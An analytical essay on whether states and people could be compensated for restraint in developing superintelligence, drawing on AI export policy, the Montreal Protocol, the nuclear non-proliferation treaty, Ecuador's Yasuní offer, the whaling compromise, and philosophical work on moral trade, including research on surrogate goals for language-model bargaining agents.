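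The American offers are more commercial. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department selected the first 33 packages of AI products for its export programme, according to a Chinese financial news service. Later that month, the department announced exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

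None of these offers appears to have been tied to a slower pace of development. The United States attaches conditions to its chip exports, but the public ones mainly concern who may use the chips. BIS (2026), the agency that runs American export controls, said in November that the country wanted the world to adopt its technology while keeping sensitive items from uses that threaten national security.

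Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the export programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals companies would make anyway. Their complaint also applies to any attempt to offer benefits in exchange for restraint, since a country has no reason to make concessions for chips it can simply buy.

Most of the recipients have no programme that could produce superintelligence, so they had little restraint to offer. Restraint by the United States and China matters most, and neither has publicly offered the other a share of its gains in return for slowing down.

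### Does sharing entrench the leaders?

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that sharing AI's benefits is likely to strengthen the countries that already dominate AI. Poorer countries have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which use what they share to gain influence. They also point to sharing's poor record in other fields. Developing countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually failed to get the resulting products in return. Many also remain behind in space technology, despite the United Nations' call for space exploration to benefit everyone.

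Events in November 2026 support their worry about dependence. The American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced chips also began requiring licences to export them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The stated reason was the risk that chips would be diverted elsewhere. The rule took effect three days after the government filed it, and it exempts certain buyers headquartered in the United States. Brazil had signed up to China's new organisation in July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and so had Indonesia. Nothing suggests that this was why they were on the list, but governments in their position could reasonably wonder whether it was.

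Supporters of sharing can reply that, without a deal, most of these countries would still depend on AI bought from American or Chinese companies, but would have no dividend and no vote. Even an unequal agreement can therefore leave them better off. This reply is weaker for a country that would have to give up a promising programme of its own, and weaker still if the ban is permanent. Such a country would lose the chance to make its own discoveries with superintelligence, and the leading countries would decide which of their discoveries to share.

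The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to accept some dependence. Many developing countries already have high public debts and can't afford expensive AI industries. They have more to gain from making it easier for businesses to use existing AI. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't cover what a government should do if its supplier cuts it off.

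Votes would help only if they could change a decision. At the launch of China's organisation, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But MacAskill would give the United States a majority, and MIRI's draft would start with a council of only the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a two-member council reflects who has power over AI and that a small council can respond faster. It expects other states with significant power or leverage to be added.

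Countries that want better terms would therefore need leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India has some because it is the largest open market for technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. MacAskill recommends that a few democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, because together they could demand more than any could alone. His candidates include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most developing countries have nothing comparable to withhold, and would have to combine their markets to get more than the leaders already want to give.

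## What happened when states were paid to join or hold back

India and China had this kind of leverage in 1990, when rich countries were trying to eliminate the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and could not succeed if the two most populous countries kept making them. The rich countries paid, and the arrangement worked well. Three other attempts to secure restraint by offering something in return went less smoothly: the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Ecuador's proposal to leave oil in the ground, and a compromise over whaling. The whaling talks matter most here because many of the objectors thought it was wrong to kill any whales at all.

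### A fund for the ozone layer

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators and air conditioners. Few governments disputed the goal, but they disagreed about who should bear the cost, since rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and poorer ones would soon need the chemicals for their own industries. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate from the time that India and China alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

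The Montreal Protocol first offered developing countries a ten-year delay before its limits applied to them. It also penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. These terms attracted few of the countries that mattered. China and India attended the June 1990 meeting in London as non-members, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

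At that meeting, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. The United States had opposed the idea because it feared setting a precedent. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and a decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group. China joined the Protocol soon afterwards, and India followed in 1992. A year after the London meeting, 17 more countries had joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

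It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed. A country that imported its CFCs had an obvious reason to join, but India and China could make their own and might have supplied other countries outside the treaty. DeSombre judges that the Fund was enough to bring India and China in and that the trade limits would not have been. Both countries knew about the limits for years and stayed out until there was money, which fits this view. But the limits were only starting to take effect in 1990 and would have hurt outsiders more as membership grew, so the limits and the Fund probably reinforced each other.

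By 2025, governments had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund and it had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The payments averaged a little over $110 million a year and went to projects in 144 countries. The Fund counts 510,094 tonnes of chemicals phased out, weighted by how much damage each does to the ozone layer. This figure adds production to consumption, so it may count some chemicals twice. It also includes cuts that some countries might have made anyway as substitutes became cheaper. Still, the Fund reports that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals.

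The payments made the problem worse at first. Developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs until 1999, and they expected the Fund to pay for converting whatever factories they had by then. DeSombre describes how China applied for money to convert one factory making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while building others. By the late 1990s China made 90% of the world's halons. To discourage this, the Fund's committee refused to pay for factories built after August 1995 and required recipients to show that their overall use was falling. An AI agreement could likewise compensate states only for programmes that existed before talks began.

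Payers were unreliable too. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records that one speaker complained in 1992 that a great many countries had not paid their contributions.

Giving up CFCs was affordable because people wanted working refrigerators and didn't much care which gas they used. DuPont, a leading CFC maker, stopped looking for new substitutes around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Within two years, companies were announcing competitively priced replacements for some uses. Other replacements cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, but customers would have to buy them, so CFC makers could expect to profit from selling them even as they lost their existing market.

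Members can also settle later arguments about what to restrict by vote. Two-thirds of them, including a majority of rich countries and a majority of developing ones, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds everyone six months after notification, even those who voted against it. Members used this procedure to turn a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1999 into a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. Plan A's critic found that the proposal lacked this kind of rule.

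Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that countries' cuts in the late 1980s, before the Fund existed, were consistent with each acting in its own interest. They suggested that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative. If they are right, the early members needed little persuading, and payment mattered for countries like India and China, whose own interests did not yet favour a cut.

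### Civilian nuclear help in return for no bombs

When the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons and several others had considered building them. The dispute was about inequality rather than whether the weapons were dangerous. The five wanted to keep their weapons while asking everyone else to forgo them.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons receive two promises in return. Under Article IV, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology undertake to help the others. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. International inspectors check that states without weapons are not diverting civilian material into bombs.

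About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access to civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. All four now have nuclear weapons, so the offer failed with some of the governments that most wanted them. It did better with South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

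President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't account for the whole difference, because many of the states that held back were under American or Soviet protection, and some might never have built a bomb anyway. American protection was also a form of compensation, but allies received it through their alliances rather than through the treaty.

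Civilian nuclear aid also spread the ability to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the episode illustrates the risk of rewarding restraint with the technology one is trying to contain.

States without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not kept their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed and all are modernising their forces. Article VI, which commits them to pursue negotiations on disarmament, sets no deadline or target and appoints no one to judge compliance. If the treaty is seen as a staged deal, nothing in it determines when the disarmament stage must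 begin. The other members once had some leverage, because the treaty initially ran for 25 years and they could have refused to renew it, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. Their frustration was clear in 2017, when 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

A country that permanently gives something up in return for a vague promise can expect similar trouble. China, or any other state asked to stop short of superintelligence, could reasonably insist on dates, amounts and a right to leave if the leader doesn't keep its promise.

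### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

A single hectare of Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, has more tree species than are native to all of North America. At least two Indigenous groups live in the park in voluntary isolation. The Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oil fields, known together as ITT, lie beneath part of it. Ecuador needed the oil money, but conservationists and many Indigenous people wanted the oil left in the ground.

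In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the Yasuní ITT oil underground if the rest of the world paid half of the revenue Ecuador would lose. The oil was worth an estimated $7.2 billion at 2007 prices, so Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion by 2023, to spend on renewable energy, conservation and social programmes. The terms appear in the *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which held the money. Ecuador estimated that the plan would prevent 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which works out at about $9 a tonne. That was a reasonable price if the oil stayed in the ground for good and other producers didn't pump more to replace it.

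By the end of 2013 the trust fund had received only $10.2 million, less than 0.3% of the target, according to UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*. Italy gave $3.9 million, and Spain, Luxembourg and the Belgian region of Wallonia each gave between $1.2 million and $1.4 million. The only other national governments listed are Chile, Colombia, Georgia and Turkey, which gave $100,000 each, and Ecuador itself. Americas Quarterly reported $13 million in donations and another $116 million in pledges, together less than 4% of the target.

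Countries had good reasons not to contribute. Every country would benefit from a stable climate whether it paid or not, and a later Ecuadorian government could decide to drill. Some people also disliked being asked, a reaction Michigan Public (2013) summed up as "Pay us or we'll shoot the trees." When President Rafael Correa ended the offer in August 2013, he said, "We weren't asking for charity," and described it as a request to share responsibility (PBS, 2013). Whether Ecuador was asking for compensation or demanding a ransom depends on the default, which is whether Ecuador was entitled to drill or the world had a right to an intact forest.

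By then Correa put the value of the oil at $18 billion. Half of that would have been $9 billion, so the price of not drilling had more than doubled while Ecuador was raising the money. UNDP had returned $8.6 million to contributors by the end of 2014 and had passed nothing on to projects. Drilling in the block began in 2016.

Ecuadorians later tried to settle the question with a single vote. In August 2023 they voted by 5.2 million to 3.6 million to stop extraction in the block, which was then producing about 57,000 barrels a day, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador referendum halts oil extraction in Yasuni National Park* (2023). The Constitutional Court had already ruled that a vote to stop would be binding and that the government would have to shut down the wells within a year.

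Ecuador had still not shut down the oil block by August 2026. Oil was still flowing, and the government was proposing to take until 2034 to finish the shutdown, according to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026). The block produced only 11.2% less oil in 2024 than in 2023, as Bermeo Guarderas, who brought the case for the campaigners, told the court in 2025. The filing comes from one side of the dispute, but its production figures come from the state oil company. The block has almost 250 wells. The government says it closed five of them in 2024, while media reports say ten, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025).

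Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the delay. In June 2024 a pipeline emergency forced the operator to cut output from 51,465 barrels a day to 7,590 within about a week. Production was nearly back to normal two weeks later. Permanently plugging the wells takes much longer, but the court had treated that separately from stopping the flow.

Ecuador tried both a bargain and a vote, and neither has stopped the drilling. The bargain failed because too few countries paid. The result of the vote was clear, but the government had to carry it out and would lose revenue by doing so, with nothing in return. Compensation for closing the wells might have made the result easier to enforce, but the bargain had ended ten years earlier.

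### The whaling compromise

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has had a moratorium on commercial whaling since 1986. In 2010 Japan was still hunting whales under an exemption for scientific research, and Norway and Iceland, which had formally objected to the moratorium, were hunting commercially. *Whale deal falls* (Black, 2010) described a divide between governments that saw whales as a natural resource to harvest sustainably and governments that saw them as special, intelligent creatures that nobody should harpoon.

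When negotiators could not reach a consensus, the chair and vice-chair of the International Whaling Commission wrote a compromise themselves, the "proposed Consensus Decision" (International Whaling Commission, 2010). For ten years, the three whaling countries would stop setting their own catch limits and would accept strict monitoring and Commission limits well below their existing catches (MercoPress, 2010). Japan's Antarctic catch would fall to 410 whales in the next season and to 205 from 2015 (Wild Singapore News, *Compromise proposes Japan slash Antarctic whaling*, 2010).

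No money was involved. The whaling countries would gain legal approval for a smaller hunt, and Japan would be able to whale commercially near its own coast, which one of its officials called a "long-term cherished desire" in *Commission proposes limited commercial whale hunts* (2010). In return, opponents would see fewer whales killed, roughly 500 to 1,000 fewer a year according to *Japan's Withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission*, a first-person account by a supporter of the plan.

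If opponents had cared only about how many whales were killed, the plan would have been clearly better than the default, but many rejected it. A campaigner quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Says Adjusted Compromise on Whaling Falls Short* (2010) said the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary and the moratorium "should be set in stone, not set aside". The two sides also disagreed about whether the moratorium would survive. The Commission's announcement said the plan would keep it, while IISD's *62nd IWC Meeting Postpones Decision on Lifting Moratorium* described the plan as suspending it. Both descriptions were partly true, because the ban would have stayed in the rules while the Commission approved hunting quotas.

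The terms of the deal were an obstacle as well as principle. New Zealand's foreign minister wanted a deal that was "significantly better than the status quo", which sounds like a request for better terms. Japan's agriculture minister wanted a larger quota of minke whales. After two years of formal talks, the members met in Agadir, Morocco, in June 2010 and put off the decision. According to the supporter's account, they rejected the plan without any deliberation because anti-whaling countries would have had to concede too much. The International Whaling Commission's *Chair’s Summary Report* gives a more hopeful picture, in which members were very close on some issues but still divided over the moratorium, catch numbers, research whaling, sanctuaries and trade. Negotiators can compromise more easily on catch numbers than on whether commercial whaling should be legal at all.

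The plan was never revived in that form. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research, though Japan later resumed hunting there under a new programme. In 2019 Japan left the Commission, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Opponents eventually got the end of Antarctic whaling and Japan got its coastal hunt, much as they might have under a deal, but the Commission no longer had any say over Japan's catch.

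The refusal therefore looks less harmful in hindsight than it did to supporters of the compromise. Opponents kept the moratorium without approving any commercial hunting, and Antarctic whaling ended anyway. But they gave up a smaller catch in the years before it ended and a system of oversight that included Japan.

*Almost Saving Whales* (2012) gives another reason why the dispute was hard to settle. International regulation had dramatically reduced whaling since the 1960s and brought almost all species out of danger of extinction, yet the Commission was in a crisis it might not survive. When whales were close to extinction, people who wanted to hunt them in future and people who wanted nobody to hunt them had a common interest in protecting them. As the whales recovered, that common interest weakened, but the two sides still disagreed about whether hunting whales was morally acceptable.

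### Evidence from 211 treaties

Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often payment works. The ozone treaty is famous because it succeeded, and nobody keeps a complete list of offers that governments declined in private.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), studied a much larger sample of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded each one's main features and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. The table gives the estimated difference each feature made to the number of ratifications, with the others held constant.

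| Feature | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |
| Aid available to all members | 79% more |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring or enforcement | No clear difference |

An increase of 648% means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. Some of that increase probably comes from the kind of treaty that offers aid rather than from the aid itself. Large United Nations agreements on climate or biodiversity tend to include money for poorer countries, and might attract many members even without it. Bernauer and colleagues also point out that the monitoring and enforcement provisions may have been too weak to deter anyone.

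The result for dispute procedures supports the critic of Plan A who argued that governments would be reluctant to sign an agreement without such a procedure. The result for targets is less encouraging, because a limit on training runs is the kind of precise obligation that seems to deter countries.

The study is good evidence that payments bring countries into agreements. Its main limitation is that it measures ratification rather than what countries do afterwards. It also counts a ratification by a country with no chemical factories as much as one by China, so it doesn't show whether payments bring in the countries that matter.

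### How superintelligence compares

| Dispute | Agreement about the harm | Cost of restraint | Ability to verify | Moral opposition to any compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Broad, and growing as evidence came in | Low once substitutes existed | Good, despite smuggling | Little |
| Nuclear weapons | Broad | High for states with dangerous rivals | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Some, mainly to letting five states keep theirs |
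| Yasuní | Broad about the forest, less so about who should pay | Billions of dollars for a fairly poor country | Easy | Some, from people who saw a ransom |
| Whaling | Little, since the sides disagreed about whether killing whales was a harm | Small in money | Fairly easy with observers on ships | Strong |
| Superintelligence | Little | Possibly enormous | Feasible for large data centres, hard for research | Strong among some objectors |

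Governments began negotiating over ozone before scientists had established how much damage the chemicals were doing, so governments can act without certainty. But the uncertainty about AI will probably be harder to resolve, judging by the forecasting tournament. The Protocol also worked without perfect verification. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the CFCs in use in the 1990s may have come from the black market, but the smuggling only delayed the ozone layer's recovery. A single hidden project to build superintelligence could do far more damage than a shipment of smuggled CFCs.

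Existing models and narrow AI systems are only partial substitutes for superintelligence. They could provide some of the medicines and economic growth that people hope for, and an agreement could pay for more research of that kind. This might satisfy a government that mainly wants better hospitals, but it would not satisfy one that wants superintelligence to stay ahead of a rival, because the rival could use the same substitutes.

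The nuclear treaty is the closest precedent in that respect. Like AI, nuclear technology had great military value and civilian uses that were hard to separate from the dangerous ones, and a few leading powers wanted to limit everyone else. The treaty worked best for states that had another source of security. Inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and AI research would be easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Unlike the treaty, an agreement on superintelligence would have to require the leading powers to stop at the same time as everyone else.

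A fixed payment for not building superintelligence would have the same problem as the Yasuní offer. The oil Ecuador offered to leave in the ground became more valuable while it waited for the money, and the gains from superintelligence would probably look larger as AI improved. A sum that seemed generous in 2027 could look trivial in 2030. Ownership shares would keep their appeal better because their value could grow with those gains. Ecuador also needed contributions from many governments, each of which could leave the cost to the others. The United States could avoid that problem by making China an offer by itself.

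The whaling talks are the best warning that people who object to superintelligence as such may reject a deal that improves things by their own standards, because it requires them to approve something they consider wrong. But the anti-whaling governments could refuse a deal and expect whaling to continue on a small scale, while someone who thinks a race will probably kill everyone has much more to lose by holding out for a perfect agreement.

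Negotiators could also avoid asking firm opponents of superintelligence to approve any stage of its development. The whaling compromise required opponents of whaling to vote for a quota of whales for others to kill. Opponents of superintelligence might find it easier to sign an agreement that restricts dangerous development and leaves everything else to national law.

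## Trades between people with different moral views

The 2010 whaling package offered opponents of whaling a smaller hunt and nothing they might have valued on other moral grounds. But people who disagree about one moral question usually care about other things too, to different degrees, so they may have something to trade.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views", which neither party has to change.

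### Ord's examples

Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria wouldn't give that much just to help the poor, but she is happy to do it because Paul's change roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul gives up a small convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about.

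Direct opponents can trade as well. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still each send $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would give his other $9,000 to his campaign.

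The trade can also work when both people are somewhat overconfident. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each think their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then see the two donations together as a net gain of $500 for their own side. Both should still prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, as long as a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

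In a pure moral trade, both parties think the result is morally better. Ord calls other trades mixed, such as Victoria paying a stranger to become a vegetarian. Paying an AI company to slow down would be a mixed trade if the company only wanted the money.

Sometimes no simple exchange suits both sides. Two people might achieve more by working on the same project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's. Suppose, for illustration, that each values working alone at 10, joint work on their own project at 16, and joint work on the other's project at 8. If they toss a coin and both join the winner's project, each can expect 12. They might do better with a side payment, in which the person whose project they choose redirects some charitable giving to a charity the other prefers. If the giver loses 3 by this and the other gains 5, both end up with 13. Few people would toss a coin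 over whether to build superintelligence, so trades about it would probably rely on payments.

Some trades of this kind already happen between organisations and governments. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc gives the example of Conservation International, which bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987. In return, Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. The deal needed only one buyer, unlike Ecuador's proposed deal over its oil. More than 140 similar debt swaps have followed.

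### Did you do it, and would you have done it anyway?

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. One is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party did what it promised. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but they can check on each other and end the deal if one of them cheats, or each can deposit money that they lose if they break the deal. Ord adds that someone with a strict rule against breaking promises makes an especially good partner.

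Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria got nothing for her money. Contracts can't solve this problem, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done without the deal. Ord expects the problem to be smallest in trades that last a year or less, between friends or people known for their honesty.

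Both kinds of trust would matter in a trade over AI. Inspectors could check whether a company had stopped a large training run, but not whether it would have stopped without payment. For example, if objectors had paid Anthropic to put off training its next model, they would have paid for a delay that was happening anyway.

A company could announce an alarming project in order to be paid to cancel it, just as a government might start an AI programme in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord expects people would stop offering such trades if they strongly believed the offers made things worse. But they might not find out, because they would need to know which projects companies had announced only for the payment.

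### What opponents and supporters could exchange

The trades in this part are illustrations, and nobody has proposed them as policy. Suppose Ruth thinks building superintelligence is wrong, while Dan thinks delaying it is wrong because people are dying of diseases it might cure.

The easiest trade would work like Rebecca and Christopher's. If Ruth and Dan each planned to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns, they could instead give the money to research that uses narrow AI to find new medicines. The balance between the campaigns would stay about the same, and Ruth and Dan would both support the research.

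A more ambitious trade would compensate Dan's side for the delay itself. Suppose Dan expects a year's delay to cause 100,000 deaths, and health charities can save a life for $5,000. If Ruth's allies gave those charities $500 million that they would not otherwise have given, the donation would prevent as many deaths as Dan expects the delay to cause. If they gave slightly more, someone who simply counts lives should prefer the delay. But if Dan expects a year's delay to cause 20 million deaths, the price rises to $100 billion, and charities would probably run out of people they could save for $5,000 each. The trade would also fail if Dan cares mostly about how soon humanity can spread through space. Dan also can't bring about a delay by himself, so he can offer only his vote, his donations and his support for a law.

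Supporters of superintelligence could also make promises about what happens after someone builds it:

| Promise | Whom it might satisfy | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Protected regions where people run the courts, schools and clinics without superintelligence | People who want to keep their own way of life | People who think nobody should live under machine decisions |
| Limits on use, such as no superintelligent judges or weapons | People who object to particular uses | People who object to building it at all |
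| A fixed share of the profits for a cause that objectors choose | People who care more about that cause than about AI | People who think the money is tainted |

None of these promises would satisfy someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, because the disaster would reach protected regions too.

Protected regions suit people whose moral rules apply only to themselves. Pelc describes two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that both can keep their holy days. Neither minds what the other does on those days. Pelc counts this as ordinary trade because he says the parties to a moral trade want to change each other's behaviour. Ord's broader definition of moral trade may include it. Under either definition, a community that wants to live without superintelligence is easier to satisfy than one that wants everybody to live without it.

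Limits on use work best when a few uses account for most of the value. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the method. The two sides agree that the company may use it only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps its most important uses, and the campaigners prevent most of the suffering.

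### Dividing the resources of the future

Much larger trades would be possible if superintelligence gave people access to other stars and galaxies. In another of Tomasik's examples, from 2013, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of controlling the first artificial general intelligence and imposing its values. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each expects 50 from a fight.

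The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik suggests that each side might value this compromise at 60, because each gets what it cares about most.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a trade with still larger gains. Suppose most people want a good future of a familiar kind, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can also gain by trading if they want different kinds of planet, or if one wants resources sooner than the other. They might even share the same resources,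 as when a group that values only bliss and one that mainly values wisdom create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

The gains from trade shrink when both groups want all the resources for incompatible uses. If each group considers twice as many galaxies twice as good, a guaranteed half is worth the same to it as a 50% chance of getting them all. According to the essay, similar views can therefore be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two people who value the worship of different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

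The table compares these cases, assuming that each side has an even chance of winning a fight that costs nothing.

| What the two sides want | Value of a fight to each | Value of a deal to each |
|---|---|---|
| One wants the Milky Way, the other wants everything else | 50 | Nearly 100 |
| Both care most about different parts of the same thing | 50 | About 60 |
| Both want everything, and twice as much is twice as good | 50 | 50 from an even split |
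| Both want everything, and twice as much is four times as good | 50 | 25 from an even split |

The last row follows Tomasik's example of someone who thinks a brain twice as large is worth four times as much. Such people would rather gamble than share, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. They could still toss a coin, which would be worth 50 to each side and avoid the damage of a fight.

Forethought's essay mentions the danger that, under majority rule, a majority might ban something a minority values. Trade would let the minority keep it by offering the majority something in return. Tomasik adds that guaranteeing the survival of people on Earth should take few resources compared with all those in space. A group with enormous plans for other galaxies could therefore promise to leave Earth alone while giving up little.

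People may also have reason to agree early. Today they mostly want things they can have enough of, such as health and a comfortable home. Once they can afford all of those, their remaining wishes may have no upper limit and so be harder to satisfy together. Forethought's essay collection *better futures* adds that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may find it easier to agree on a fair way of reflecting now than once they know the results.

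Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break, which would remove much of the problem of trust. But people bargaining over whether to build superintelligence would have to make and enforce their agreement without its help. A promise of distant galaxies is also worth nothing to Ruth if she expects to die before anyone reaches them.

### Threats could cancel the gains

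People can trade better when they know more about each other's moral views, but they also learn how to hurt each other. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives them to her, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

With superintelligence, someone could threaten to create huge numbers of suffering digital minds. Even if people rarely carried out such threats, the damage could be greater than all the gains from trade. Suppose people use 99% of all resources for good purposes and 1% to carry out the worst possible threats. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 if nobody carried out a threat. But on some moral views, suffering matters much more than happiness. If bad things matter 100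 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than no future at all.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires sacrifices.

Laws against extortion would help, but Forethought doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish extortion from trade. The difficulty resembles Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Suppose a company offers to abandon a dangerous system in exchange for money. The offer is a trade, though perhaps an objectionable one, if the company would build the system anyway, but a threat if it plans to build the system only because objectors will pay to prevent it. To tell which it is, a court would have to know what the company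 would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

Another remedy is to give threats a harmless target. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests adding a "meaningless" goal to an AI agent's real ones. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives her something. Bob can instruct the agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

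Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In 101 invented scenarios, they compared a model's normal response to an ordinary threat with its response to a threat to burn money after they had given it the new goal. Simply telling a model about the goal worked poorly. Training a model on suitable examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model recognises a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

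The researchers also checked whether the models started expressing concern about burning money when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method caused the fewest side effects of this kind. But the models could only give in or refuse, while real negotiators have many other options. The method also works only if Alice believes the agent cares about burnt money.

Even a perfect surrogate goal would not stop extortion. Baumann points out that the victim may still hand over resources, which could make the extortioner more powerful. He adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides often won't know how attractive each threat is to the other, so it is hard to make the harmless target as tempting as the real one. Surrogate goals also suit AI negotiators better than people, who can't easily make themselves care about a harmless target such as burnt money.

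### Would people agree to moral trades?

Pelc tested Rebecca and Christopher's kind of trade in two surveys of Americans in 2024. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause while another person planned to give $100 to the opposing one. They could agree to send both donations to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. 86.2% agreed when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73% agreed when they were for and against abortion rights.

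Pelc made the trade less appealing in the second survey, which took place in the last days of the presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and offered public parks as the shared cause. About 83% of the 2,139 respondents still agreed to the trade, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderate ones. Respondents were almost equally likely to agree whether the survey described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed.

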